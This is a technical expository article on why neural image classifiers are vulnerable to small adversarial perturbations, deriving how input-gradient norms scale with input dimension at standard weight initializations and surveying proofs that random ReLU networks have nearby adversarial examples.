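# Input-gradient size at standard initializations and first-order adversarial vulnerability

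## Input gradients, small perturbations and starting weights

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model changes its answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the label goes from correct to wrong even though the picture looks the same to a person. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) credit Szegedy and colleagues with the discovery and give their own example, in which moving every number in one photograph up or down by 0.007 changed the label assigned by GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. That amount matches the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

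One explanation of why such small shifts matter is that a network is sensitive to them even before training. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) proved in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, with the usual random starting weights, a network's sensitivity to small coordinated changes grows like the square root of the number of inputs, almost regardless of architecture. If that carries over to trained networks, larger images are easier to attack.

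### What the gradient predicts

The input dimension d is the number of input coordinates. A colour image has three coordinates per pixel, so d is 3,072 for a 32×32 image and 150,528 for a 224×224 image. A classifier turns these d numbers into one raw score per class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability.

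The input gradient g is the vector of d derivatives of the output with respect to the input coordinates. Its i-th entry, g_i, measures how fast the output changes when only coordinate i changes. The output can be either a logit or the loss. With the standard cross-entropy loss, the loss gradient is a weighted sum of differences between logit gradients, where the weights are the probabilities the network gives the wrong classes. When the network is confident and correct, the loss gradient is therefore small even if the logit gradients are large.

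A gradient is also specific to one input. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs, so it can be far larger than the size of the gradient at a typical image.

Now add a small perturbation δ to the input. To first order, the output changes by

g·δ = g_1δ_1 + g_2δ_2 + … + g_dδ_d.

An attacker wants to make this sum as large as possible, which only makes sense if a norm limits the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is its largest coordinate in absolute value, the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates. In general, the ℓp norm is (|δ_1|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p). An ℓp attack of size ε is the most harmful perturbation whose ℓp norm is at most ε.

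Take the ℓ∞ case. Each coordinate may move by at most ε, so each term g_iδ_i is at most ε|g_i|. The attacker reaches that bound in every term at once by moving each coordinate by ε in the direction of the sign of g_i. The total is ε(|g_1| + … + |g_d|), which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. In the ℓ2 case, g·δ is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so the best δ points along g and the total is ε times the ℓ2 norm of the gradient. Hölder's inequality covers the rest: the largest first-order change under an ℓp attack is

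ε·‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm ‖g‖_q is the dual of the attack norm, and its product with the attack size ε is the network's first-order vulnerability. Applying the ℓ∞ recipe to the loss gives a practical attack that requires only one gradient computation, which Goodfellow and colleagues named the fast gradient sign method. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, the method with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9%.

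The estimate is exact only for infinitesimally small perturbations, and for larger ones the curvature of the function can dominate. It also predicts a change in the loss or in a logit, whereas an attack succeeds only if another class overtakes the predicted one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues define adversarial vulnerability as the probability, over inputs, that some perturbation within the limit changes the predicted class, and they measure the average rise in loss separately. Whether the gradient predicts this vulnerability well is an empirical question, which they and others have tested on trained networks.

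### Why random noise does so much less

Suppose the gradient at some input has three coordinates, g = (3, −2, 1), and each input coordinate may move by 0.1. The sign attack is δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the output changes by

0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6,

which is 0.1 times the ℓ1 norm, 6. Every term is positive because the attacker matched every sign.

With random noise of the same size per coordinate, each sign is a coin toss, so there are eight equally likely changes in the output: 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6. Their average is zero. Their typical size, measured as the root mean square, is about 0.37, which is 0.1 times the ℓ2 norm of the gradient, √14 ≈ 3.74. When each coordinate changes by ±ε, the gradient's ℓ1 norm therefore determines the output change for the worst choice of signs, and its ℓ2 norm determines the typical size of the change when the signs are random.

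With three coordinates, the gap between the attack and random noise is modest, and the noise matches the worst sign pattern one time in eight. The gap widens with the number of coordinates, d. If all coordinates of the gradient have the same size a, the attack changes the output by ε·a·d and random signs typically change it by ε·a·√d, so the ratio is √d. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 coordinates, so the ratio is about 388 and the chance that random signs match the worst pattern is negligible.

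Goodfellow and colleagues tried training on noisy images as a defence against adversarial examples. They point out that zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector, so this training rarely exposes a network to a harmful perturbation. One of their MNIST networks misclassified 89.4% of fast-gradient-sign examples after ordinary training, 86.2% after training with random shifts of ±ε at each pixel, and 17.9% after training on adversarial examples.

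### Comparing attacks on images of different sizes

To say that large images are easier to attack, one needs a rule for what counts as an equally large attack on a small image and on a large one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues hold the change per pixel fixed. If every coordinate moves by ε_∞, the ℓp norm of the perturbation is (d·ε_∞^p)^(1/p), so the matching sizes are

ε_p = ε_∞·d^(1/p).

The limit on perturbation size is the same at every image size for ℓ∞ attacks but grows like √d for ℓ2 attacks, where d is the number of input coordinates. For example, a shift of 1/255 in every coordinate has Euclidean length 0.22 in a 32×32 colour image and 1.52 in a 224×224 one.

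Their second reason for this rule is that it keeps the ratio of image norm to perturbation norm fixed. The average squared pixel value of a natural image hardly depends on its resolution, so the image's ℓ2 norm grows like √d, as do the ℓ2 norms of ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations. The ratio does not stay fixed for ℓ1 attacks, although the paper claims it does. The strongest first-order ℓ1 attack changes only the coordinate with the largest derivative, so the perturbation has ℓ2 norm ε_∞·d and the ratio falls as images grow.

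The predicted growth in vulnerability depends on the choice to hold the change per pixel fixed as the input dimension d increases. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the ℓ2 norm of a logit's gradient at initialization does not depend on d, so an attacker with a fixed ℓ2 radius gains nothing, to first order, from a larger image. Vulnerability to ℓ2 attacks grows like √d only because this choice lets the radius grow like √d. For ℓ∞ attacks, the radius stays constant and the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grows instead. Holding the change per pixel fixed is a reasonable stand-in for what people can see, though the paper does not establish which norm reflects human perception.

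The same choice affects how one reads experiments. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, measure attacks by mean squared error, which is the squared ℓ2 norm divided by d. Against their most robust trained models, attacks needed roughly 6 to over 20 times less mean squared error to reach a 90% success rate at 400×400 pixels than at 64×64. Robustness therefore fell steeply as measured by mean squared error, but the Euclidean length of the perturbations did not shrink, because d is 39 times larger at 400×400.

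### Why weights start at a size tied to the number of inputs

A neuron computes a weighted sum y = w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n, where n is the number of inputs, or in-degree. If the weights are independent with mean zero, and independent of the inputs, the variance of y is n times the variance of one weight times the average squared input. The factor n·Var(w) applies at every layer, so its effect compounds with depth. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) works through a case with 16 inputs per neuron and a weight standard deviation of 0.05. The factor is 16 × 0.05² = 0.04, so each layer keeps 4% of the variance, and after 20 layers almost none remains. With more than 400 inputs per neuron, the same standard deviation gives a factor above 1, and the variance grows exponentially with depth.

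The remedy is to make the variance of each weight proportional to 1/in-degree, which holds the factor steady at any width. Two versions matter here:

- LeCun initialization uses variance 1/in-degree. *Optimization for deep learning* (2019), a survey, describes it as an early proposal for networks with sigmoid activations, which are smooth and S-shaped.
- He initialization uses variance 2/in-degree. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, derived it for the ReLU, the activation function that passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero.

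The extra 2 comes from a short calculation. If a neuron's weighted sum is symmetric around zero, the ReLU removes the negative half and so halves the average square of what the next layer receives. Doubling the weight variance makes up for the loss. (Names vary: the textbook just mentioned calls the 1/in-degree rule "Xavier", while the survey gives that name to a compromise between the number of inputs and the number of outputs.)

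In a ReLU network, the 1/in-degree rule shrinks the standard deviation of the signal by a factor of √2 per layer. He and colleagues found that this did little harm in a 22-layer network, which trained under either that rule or their own. A 30-layer network trained under their rule but stalled completely under 1/in-degree. He initialization is still the default for ReLU networks in course texts such as *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026).

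Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that the weight scaling that lets a deep network learn also leaves its gradient large. Starting with smaller weights to reduce the gradient would, they say, make the output signal vanish and the network untrainable.

### From growth with d to growth with √d

The idea that vulnerability should depend on the number of inputs goes back to Goodfellow and colleagues. They argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, while many people at the time suspected the networks' extreme nonlinearity. For a single linear neuron with d weights whose average absolute value is m, the gradient is the weight vector, so the sign attack changes the output by ε·m·d. The limit ε does not grow with d, so with m held fixed, the change in output is proportional to d. Many input changes too small to notice can therefore add up to a large change in output.

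But m shrinks as inputs are added, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out. Weights with variance 1/d have a typical size of 1/√d, so the effect is ε·d/√d = ε√d. Doubling the height and width of an image quadruples d, which quadruples the predicted effect in the 2014 argument and doubles it in the corrected one. The effect of random noise does not grow with d, because the ℓ2 norm of the weight vector stays near 1. The single-neuron calculation gives only the intuition. In a convolutional network, each first-layer neuron takes input from a small patch, so its in-degree does not depend on the image size, and the full proof has to follow every path from input to output.

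Both arguments place the cause in the classifier, but other researchers place it in the data. They prove that adversarial examples are unavoidable when the inputs of each class spread widely enough over a high-dimensional space. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that images do not spread out like this, because neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues have since estimated the volume that image classes occupy and found that it shrinks at least exponentially with d, which makes one well-known bound of this kind vacuous for their images. They still consider it an open question whether the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks is mainly responsible.

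The √d law strictly holds only for networks with random weights, which nobody deploys. So one question is whether training preserves, strengthens or removes the √d growth. The other is how the gradient behaves in networks with dozens of layers. The initialization rules keep the size of the signal steady on average from one layer to the next, but it is not obvious what that implies for the gradient at a particular input, or for the largest gradient at any input, in networks that deep.

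## Why the gradient's ℓ1 norm grows with the square root of the input dimension

For a single linear neuron whose d weights have variance 1/d, the gradient's ℓ2 norm stays near 1 while its ℓ1 norm grows like √d. If the weights are Gaussian, the ℓ1 norm is about 0.80·√d, because the average absolute value of a Gaussian variable with mean zero is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times its standard deviation.

In a deep network, a change in one input coordinate reaches the output by a very large number of routes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, with He initialization, the gradient's ℓ1 norm still grows with the square root of the input dimension, as it does for a single neuron, because the variance of the weights cancels the number of routes.

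### The gradient as a sum over paths

A path is a chain of connections that starts at one input coordinate, passes through one neuron in each layer and ends at a logit. Each ReLU along the way acts as a gate. If the neuron's weighted sum is positive, the gate is open and small changes pass through unaltered. If the sum is negative, the gate is closed and blocks them. By the chain rule, the derivative of a logit f with respect to the input coordinate x_i is

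∂f/∂x_i = Σ_p σ_p·ω_p.

The sum runs over all paths p from x_i to f. For each path, ω_p is the product of the weights along it, and σ_p is 1 if every gate on the path is open and 0 otherwise.

Suppose x_i feeds two hidden neurons, A with weight 0.5 and B with weight −0.4, and these feed the logit with weights 0.6 and 0.5. With both gates open, the derivative of the logit with respect to x_i is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10. If B's gate closes, only the path through A remains and the derivative is 0.30. A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons has a million such paths from each input coordinate to the logit.

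The sum averages to zero because the weights have mean zero, so we measure its size by the average of its square. Squaring the sum gives one squared term for each path and one cross term for each pair of different paths. The cross terms average to zero. Two different paths from the same input coordinate split at some neuron, leaving it through different weights w and w′. These weights are uncorrelated with mean zero, and the weights of all other layers are independent of them, so the average of the cross term contains the factor E[w·w′] = 0. In the small example, the cross term is a product of four independent weights with mean zero, two from each path, so its average is zero.

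That leaves the squared terms. Each weight contributes its variance, 2/in-degree, and each gate contributes ½, because it is open half the time. The expected square of one path's contribution is therefore the product of 1/in-degree over the neurons on the path. In a fully connected network with d inputs and two hidden layers of widths n₁ and n₂, this product is 1/(d·n₁·n₂). The number of paths from x_i to the logit is n₁·n₂. Together,

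E[(∂f/∂x_i)²] = n₁·n₂ × 1/(d·n₁·n₂) = 1/d.

The hidden-layer widths cancel at any depth, because adding a hidden layer of width n multiplies the number of paths by n and divides the expected square of each path's contribution by n. Only the input dimension d remains, since all the paths in a given partial derivative start at the same input coordinate. Summing the expected squared derivatives over all d coordinates gives an expected squared ℓ2 norm of 1.

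This calculation includes a factor of ½ for a ReLU on the logit, but classifiers normally have no ReLU there. With a linear output layer under He initialization, the average squared coordinate of the gradient is 2/d and the ℓ2 norm is about √2. This constant factor does not affect the growth with d. LeCun initialization in a ReLU network also changes the result by a factor that depends on depth but not on d.

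### Layouts other than fully connected

For a general network, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use a random walk instead of counting paths. The walk starts at the logit and moves backwards, choosing among each neuron's incoming connections with equal probability. The probability of following a given path is the product of 1/in-degree along it, which equals the expected square of that path's contribution to the gradient. Every walk ends at some input coordinate, so the path probabilities add up to 1. The expected squared ℓ2 norm of the logit's gradient is therefore 1 for any arrangement of layers.

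Each coordinate's share of this total, the expected square of ∂f/∂x_i, is the probability that the same walk ends at x_i. If the walk is equally likely to end at any input coordinate, each share is 1/d. The paper guarantees this with a symmetry condition, called (S), which requires every input coordinate to have the same collection of in-degrees along its paths to the output.

Fully connected networks satisfy (S) exactly. Convolutional networks, whose neurons each apply a shared filter to a small patch of the image, satisfy it except near the border, where a pixel belongs to fewer patches. Padding the image periodically or with its mirror image reduces the discrepancy.

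The paper also counts strided layers, whose filters skip positions to shrink the image, as exactly symmetric when the layer size is a multiple of the stride, but the filter width must be a multiple of the stride too. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers every second pixel twice and the others once, so the expected squared derivative alternates by a factor of 2 along each axis. For one such layer, this unevenness lowers the ℓ1 norm by only about 3%. The ℓ2 result is unaffected because it does not need (S).

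### The theorems and the step to the loss

The paper states its results for the cross-entropy loss, so one more step is needed. Write P_k for the probability that the network gives class k, f_k for the logit of class k, and c for the correct class. The derivative of the loss is

∂L/∂x_i = Σ_{k≠c} P_k·∂f_k/∂x_i − (1 − P_c)·∂f_c/∂x_i.

The derivatives of different logits are uncorrelated with mean zero, because their paths end in different output weights. If one treats the probabilities as fixed numbers, the average square of the sum is

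[(1 − P_c)² + Σ_{k≠c} P_k²] / d.

This is an approximation, since the probabilities depend on the same random weights. The bracket measures how wrong or unsure the network is. If the network gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, the bracket equals 0.9, and the ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient is almost as large as that of a logit gradient. If the network gives the correct class 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly, the loss gradient's norm falls to about 0.01 times the logit gradient's. As long as the probabilities do not change with image size, the bracket does not depend on d, and the loss gradient scales with d as the logit gradients do.

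Simon-Gabriel and colleagues arrive at three statements about networks that satisfy their assumptions:

- Theorem 4 covers fully connected ReLU networks. The coordinates of each logit's gradient scale like 1/√d, the ℓq norm of the loss gradient scales like d^(1/q − 1/2), and first-order vulnerability to ℓp attacks grows like √d.
- Theorem 5 covers any feedforward ReLU network. The ℓ2 norm of each logit's gradient does not depend on d, and first-order vulnerability to ℓ2 attacks grows like √d. If the network also satisfies (S), all the conclusions of Theorem 4 hold.
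- Corollary 6 applies this to any succession of convolutional and fully connected layers, with or without strides.

For q = 2 the exponent 1/q − 1/2 is zero, and for q = 1 it is ½, which is the √d growth of the ℓ1 norm. The claim about every ℓp attack uses the paper's rule for attack sizes, ε_p = ε_∞·d^(1/p), which holds the change per pixel fixed. Multiplying the attack size by the dual norm gives

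ε_∞·d^(1/p) × d^(1/q − 1/2) = ε_∞·d^(1/p + 1/q − 1/2) = ε_∞·√d,

because 1/p + 1/q = 1.

### The assumptions

The proofs rest on five assumptions. In plain words:

- H1: every neuron after the input has a ReLU, whose gate is open half the time, independently of the weights.
- H2: the neurons form layers, and a path visits each layer at most once.
- H3: every weight has mean zero and variance 2/in-degree.
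- H4: weights in different layers are independent.
- H5: two different weights on connections that leave the same neuron are uncorrelated.

He initialization guarantees H3, H4 and H5, and ordinary layered networks satisfy H2. Convolutional layers reuse their weights, but two connections that leave the same neuron always use different filter entries, so H5 holds for them too.

H1 is the doubtful assumption, because a gate opens or closes according to the sign of a weighted sum and so cannot be independent of the weights in that sum. For example, if a neuron has one positive input and no bias (the constant that a neuron may add to its weighted sum), its gate is open exactly when the weight is positive. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues say that H1 is usually a very good approximation and cite earlier work for support.

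We can calculate the average square exactly. In the one-input example, the gate depends only on the weight's sign, which does not affect the weight's square. If the weight's distribution is symmetric around zero, then E[w²·gate] = ½·E[w²], as H1 would give.

With several inputs, reverse the signs of all the weights into the neuron, and of its bias. With symmetric distributions, the reversed values are exactly as likely as the original ones. The weighted sum changes sign, so an open gate closes and a closed gate opens, but the product of any two of the weights stays the same. Averaging over the two cases gives

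E[w·w′·gate] = ½·E[w·w′].

The gate contributes the factor of ½ assumed in H1, and the cross terms still vanish. This argument works only for products of an even number of weights. For example, the average of a single weight times its gate is not zero, because positive weights on positive inputs tend to open the gate.

Hanin (2018), in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, used this symmetry to prove a theorem, applying it one layer at a time from the output backwards. The theorem covers fully connected networks with real ReLU gates, independent symmetric weights of variance 2/in-degree, and independent symmetric biases that have zero probability of taking any particular value. At any fixed input, the average square of each derivative is exactly 1/d, whatever the depth and widths. The value is 1/d rather than 2/d because his networks also have a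 ReLU on the output. Gaussian and uniform weights, the two usual choices, both meet the symmetry requirement.

In *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, Hanin and Nica (2018) extended the result from the gradient's average square to its whole distribution. Their proof attaches two random signs to every neuron. One multiplies all the neuron's incoming weights and its bias, and the other multiplies all its outgoing weights. Since the weights are distributed symmetrically around zero, the altered network has the same distribution as the original.

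With the original weights held fixed, each sign is an independent fair coin toss. In the first layer, the sign on a neuron's incoming weights decides whether its gate is open, so the gate is also a fair coin toss. The neuron's two signs affect the weights in the gradient formula only through their product. Because the sign on the outgoing weights is tossed separately, this product is a fair coin toss independent of the gate. Given the outcomes in the first layer, the same reasoning applies to the second layer, and so on to the output. Apart from a random sign on each output, the gradient therefore has exactly the distribution it would have if independent coin tosses replaced all the gates.

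In a network without biases, if every gate in a layer is closed, the next layer receives only zeros, so its weighted sums are zero and have no sign. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) handles this case by using a coin toss to set the gate of any neuron whose sum is exactly zero, and then proves the replacement for weights from any symmetric distribution. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) shows that, at a nonzero input, a network with L hidden layers of width N needs this convention with probability at most 1 − (1 − 2^(−N))^L, which is negligible even for a width of 64.

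These results hold at a single input chosen without knowledge of the weights. The input with the largest gradient depends on the weights, so the gates there may not behave like independent coin tosses. The average of 1/d therefore describes the gradient at a given image but does not bound the Lipschitz constant.

Hanin also warns that his conclusions do not directly carry over to convolutional networks, because he assumes that all nonzero weights are independent. For the average square, the symmetry argument still appears to hold when weights are shared. If we work backwards from the output, the two paths in any surviving product run through the same neuron at every layer, so reversing the signs of that neuron's filter and bias is enough. Results about the whole distribution of the gradient need more than this argument, because neurons that share a filter also have related gates.

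### From average squares to the ℓ1 norm

An average square of 1/d per coordinate limits the average ℓ1 norm to at most √d, because a vector's ℓ1 norm is at most √d times its ℓ2 norm, but the ℓ1 norm could be much smaller. For example, if each random network's gradient had a single nonzero coordinate of size 1, at a random position, the average square of each coordinate would still be 1/d, but the ℓ1 norm would be 1 for every image size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state their results as orders of magnitude and do not rule out this case.

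In fully connected networks with Gaussian weights, later layers can change the length of the input gradient but cannot concentrate it on a few pixels. If we replace the gates with coin tosses and hold the tosses and all later weights fixed, the gradient is a weighted sum of the first-layer weight vectors, with coefficients that do not depend on the first layer. Its d coordinates are therefore independent Gaussian variables with the same variance, so for large d its ℓ1 norm is close to 0.80·√d times its ℓ2 norm, as for the single neuron.

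Dirksen and colleagues prove a high-probability version for fully connected networks with L hidden layers of width N, where N is at least a constant times L²·ln(eL) and the biases are symmetric or zero. At any fixed nonzero input, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient lies between two constant multiples of √d with probability at least 1 − exp(−c·min(d, N/L²)), for some constant c > 0. Their formula has d in place of √d because they use variance 2/N in the first layer and variance 1 in the last. Multiplying their gradients by √(2/d) converts them to He initialization. The proof does not give values for the constants, so it confirms the growth rate but not the factor 0.80.

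Their theorem also corrects the growth rate for ℓ1 attacks. The first-order effect of an ℓ1 attack depends on the largest coordinate of the gradient, and the largest of d Gaussian variables exceeds the typical one by a factor of order √(ln d). For ℓ1 attacks scaled to a fixed change per pixel, first-order vulnerability therefore grows like √(d·ln d), slightly faster than the √d in Theorem 4, which is correct for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

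### A worked example

An image whose d coordinates have mean zero and variance 1 after normalization has ℓ2 norm √d. Suppose a wide, fully connected random network without biases receives this image, and its logit gradient has ℓ2 norm 1. In such a network the logit equals the gradient times the input, f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, and Bartlett and colleagues show that with Gaussian weights the gradient points in a uniformly random direction. The dot product of a random unit vector with a vector of length √d is typically about 1 in size, so the logit is typically about 1 in size at every resolution.

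The attack size here is 0.08% of the pixel range, the value that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use in their experiments on image size. That is about a fifth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image file. Their normalization divides pixel values by a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the attack size is 0.0008/0.2 = 0.004 in normalized units. The first-order changes in the logit are as follows.

| Image | Input dimension d | ℓ1 norm of the gradient | Change under the sign attack | Typical change under random signs |
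|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×32×32 | 3,072 | 44 | 0.18 | 0.004 |
| 3×224×224 | 150,528 | 310 | 1.24 | 0.004 |
| 3×256×256 | 196,608 | 354 | 1.4 | 0.004 |

The attack shifts the logit by less than a fifth of its typical size at 32×32 pixels, and by more than its typical size at 256×256. If the sign of the logit decides between two classes, and the logit varies across random networks like a standard Gaussian variable, the attack reverses the decision in about 14% of networks at the lower resolution and 84% at the higher one. Random noise of the same size per pixel has almost no effect at either resolution.

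These figures come from the gradient alone and assume that the network stays close to linear over the whole perturbation. They depend more on that assumption as the perturbation grows. For a shift of one full 8-bit step, which is about five times larger, the same formula would give a logit change of about 0.9 for the small image and about 7 for the large one.

The important quantity in the example is the size of the change relative to the size of the logit. Multiplying all the weights of a bias-free ReLU network by a positive constant scales the logits and their gradients by the same factor, without changing any classification. The √2 from a linear output layer cancels out of this ratio for the same reason. However, larger logits mean more extreme probabilities, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues caution that rescaling the weights changes the damage measured by cross-entropy.

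### How far "whatever the architecture" reaches

The paper's abstract claims the result for "many standard network architectures". Corollary 6 covers fully connected, convolutional and strided layers in any order, at any width and depth. This includes the basic design of many image classifiers, but the corollary omits some types of layer.

Residual networks use a skip connection to add the input of a block of layers to its output. This connection has a fixed weight of 1, so it violates H3, which requires a random weight with mean zero and variance 2/in-degree. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues say that the principles of their analysis extend naturally to residual networks, but their theorems do not cover these networks. The corollary also leaves out max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each block of neurons, and batch normalization, which rescales the signals in each channel using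 statistics from a batch of images. The trained networks in the paper's experiments use batch normalization, and some use max-pooling, so those experiments go beyond what the theorems cover.

The theory predicts smaller gradients with average pooling. An average-pooling layer replaces each block of *a* neurons with their mean, so each of its connections has the fixed weight 1/*a* and contributes a factor of 1/*a*² to the expected square of a path through it. A random connection into an ordinary neuron with in-degree *a* contributes 1/*a* on average, after its gate. The expected square of each path through the pooling layer is therefore *a* times smaller than it would be through an ordinary layer.

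The paper's Theorem 11 states the result for a network of convolutional and fully connected layers with n average-pooling layers among them, which average over a₁, …, aₙ neurons. The ℓ2 norm of a logit's gradient scales like

1/√(a₁⋯aₙ),

and each coordinate scales like 1/√(d·a₁⋯aₙ). The pooling blocks must not overlap. If one neuron fed two blocks, two paths could part there through fixed positive weights, and their cross term would not average to zero.

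If a network shrinks the image to a single value per channel using only average pooling, the product a₁⋯aₙ equals the number of pixels, and the ℓ1 norm of the gradient no longer grows with image size. The theorem then implies that first-order vulnerability stays constant as images grow. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that such a network would be completely robust, which is too strong, because a constant vulnerability can still be large enough for an attack to succeed.

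They tested the prediction on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. Each network had six convolutional layers with 64 channels, each followed by batch normalization and a ReLU. After every second convolution, a pooling layer reduced each 2×2 block to a single value by averaging, taking the maximum or striding, depending on the version of the network. All three versions ended with average pooling and a linear layer. The team trained 20 networks of each version.

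By the formula, three averages over four neurons each should make the gradient √(4·4·4) = 8 times smaller than striding does. After training, the three kinds of network had very similar accuracy, and those with average pooling were the most robust, as predicted. But the networks with average pooling were still more vulnerable than the theorem implied. Their gradients after training were about ten times larger than at initialization and than predicted, which did not happen in the strided networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suspect that training violates their assumptions more severely in networks with average pooling, but they do not establish why.

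## Proofs that random networks have nearby adversarial examples

A gradient gives a function's slope at only one input, so a large gradient does not prove that the output changes sign nearby. For example, the function f(x) = 0.5 + max(0, 0.5 − 10x) has output 1 and slope −10 at x = 0, so a linear extrapolation reaches zero at x = 0.1. But the max term becomes zero at x = 0.05, and the output stays at 0.5 for every larger x.

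Five papers from 2020 to 2025 prove that random networks seldom avoid nearby adversarial examples in this way. All five consider a network with a single output, whose sign decides between two classes, and measure perturbations by their ℓ2 norm. An adversarial example for an input x is then an input that gives the opposite sign and whose distance from x is much smaller than the norm of x.

### The distance to a sign change

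If f were exactly linear, moving a distance t against the gradient would lower the output by t·‖∇f(x)‖₂. A positive output would reach zero at distance

|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖₂,

and no shorter perturbation would do.

In a ReLU network without biases, f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, because with the gates fixed as they are at x the network only multiplies x by a product of matrices, and that product is the gradient. If θ is the angle between the gradient and the input, the distance equals

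|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖₂ = ‖x‖₂·|cos θ|.

With Gaussian weights, the gradient's direction is uniformly random, so its cosine with the input is about 1/√d. The estimated distance is therefore about ‖x‖₂/√d, regardless of the network's depth or the scale of its weights. For an image normalized to length √d, this distance is about 1 at every resolution, which is 1.8% of the image's length at 32×32 pixels and 0.26% at 224×224.

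Turning this estimate into a proof requires a bound on how much the gradient changes along the step. Bartlett and colleagues use the fact that the error of the linear estimate is at most the length of the step times the largest change in the gradient within that distance of x. A step twice as long as the estimate requires therefore flips the sign as long as the gradient changes by less than half its length at x.

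### Layers that shrink

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, study fully connected ReLU networks with Gaussian weights and a fixed number of layers, where each layer has a vanishing fraction of the neurons in the previous one. They prove that for any fixed nonzero input x of dimension d, with probability approaching 1 as d grows, an adversarial example exists at a distance of ‖x‖₂/√d, up to a logarithmic factor and a constant that depends on depth. Gradient flow, which follows the gradient continuously, finds the example, and so does gradient descent with small enough steps.

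Their proof shows only that the gradient cannot become small, not that it stays nearly constant. A random matrix that maps many inputs to few outputs can produce an output in any direction, even without most of its columns. Closing a gate amounts to deleting a column of the next weight matrix. The gradient's length is therefore at least some positive constant wherever a fixed fraction of the gates in each layer is open.

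Now normalize x to length √d. The output is then at most about √(ln d), and within a distance of that order only about ln d of the firmly open gates can close. If the narrowest hidden layer has many more than ln d neurons, enough gates stay open, and gradient flow lowers the output at a steady rate until it crosses zero. (The theorem as stated requires only that this width grow without limit, but the proof relies on the stronger condition.)

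For any distribution of inputs, most random networks have adversarial examples close to most inputs. The vulnerability therefore comes from the network rather than the data, so the result also covers tasks for which some other classifier is robust. Daniely and Schacham argue that these are the interesting tasks, since people solve them without being fooled.

An earlier proof by Shamir and colleagues inspired Daniely and Schacham's. Its attack changes only a few input coordinates but does not limit how far each one moves. Daniely and Schacham give a linear classifier on inputs between −1 and 1 for which such an attack must move some coordinate by order √d, far outside that range.

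They also ran a small experiment on networks trained to separate even from odd MNIST digits, with 100 neurons in every hidden layer. With images scaled to length 28, so that ‖x‖₂/√d = 1, gradient descent found most adversarial examples at a distance of a few units. This agrees with the predicted order of magnitude, but the experiment used only one image size, so it doesn't test how the distance depends on d.

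### One gradient step in a two-layer network

Daniely and Schacham conjectured that the layers need not shrink. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) confirmed this for networks with one hidden layer wider than the input, and showed that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example. For ReLU networks with input dimension d, the theorem requires the number of hidden neurons to be at least a constant times d·log²d and well below exp(d^0.24). For an input of length √d, the perturbation has constant length, apart from a factor √(log(1/γ)), where γ is the allowed probability of failure.

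The argument is simplest for smooth activation functions, where second derivatives measure how fast the gradient changes. In a random network with one hidden layer, the second derivatives are of order 1/√d in every direction, up to logarithmic factors, while the gradient has constant length. The input would therefore have to move a distance of about √d to change the gradient substantially, but only about 1 to flip the output's sign. The theorem for smooth activations also allows narrow hidden layers, and requires only that the width be less than exponential in d.

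A ReLU network has no useful second derivative because its gradient jumps whenever a gate switches, so Bubeck and colleagues bound how many gates switch. A hidden neuron's weighted sum is typically about 1 in size, and moving the input x a distance R in a given direction changes the sum by about R/√d. Only gates whose sums were already that close to zero can switch. For a 224×224 colour image and R = 1, a move perpendicular to x switches about one gate in 1,200.

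That count applies to a direction chosen without knowledge of the weights. The attacker chooses the direction after seeing them, so the bound must hold for every direction at once. The standard method is to lay a fine grid over the ball around x, show that the bound is unlikely to fail at any given grid point, add up the failure probabilities, and extend the bound to the points in between. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension, so the probability of failure at each must be exponentially small. Both limits on the width of the ReLU network come from this step.

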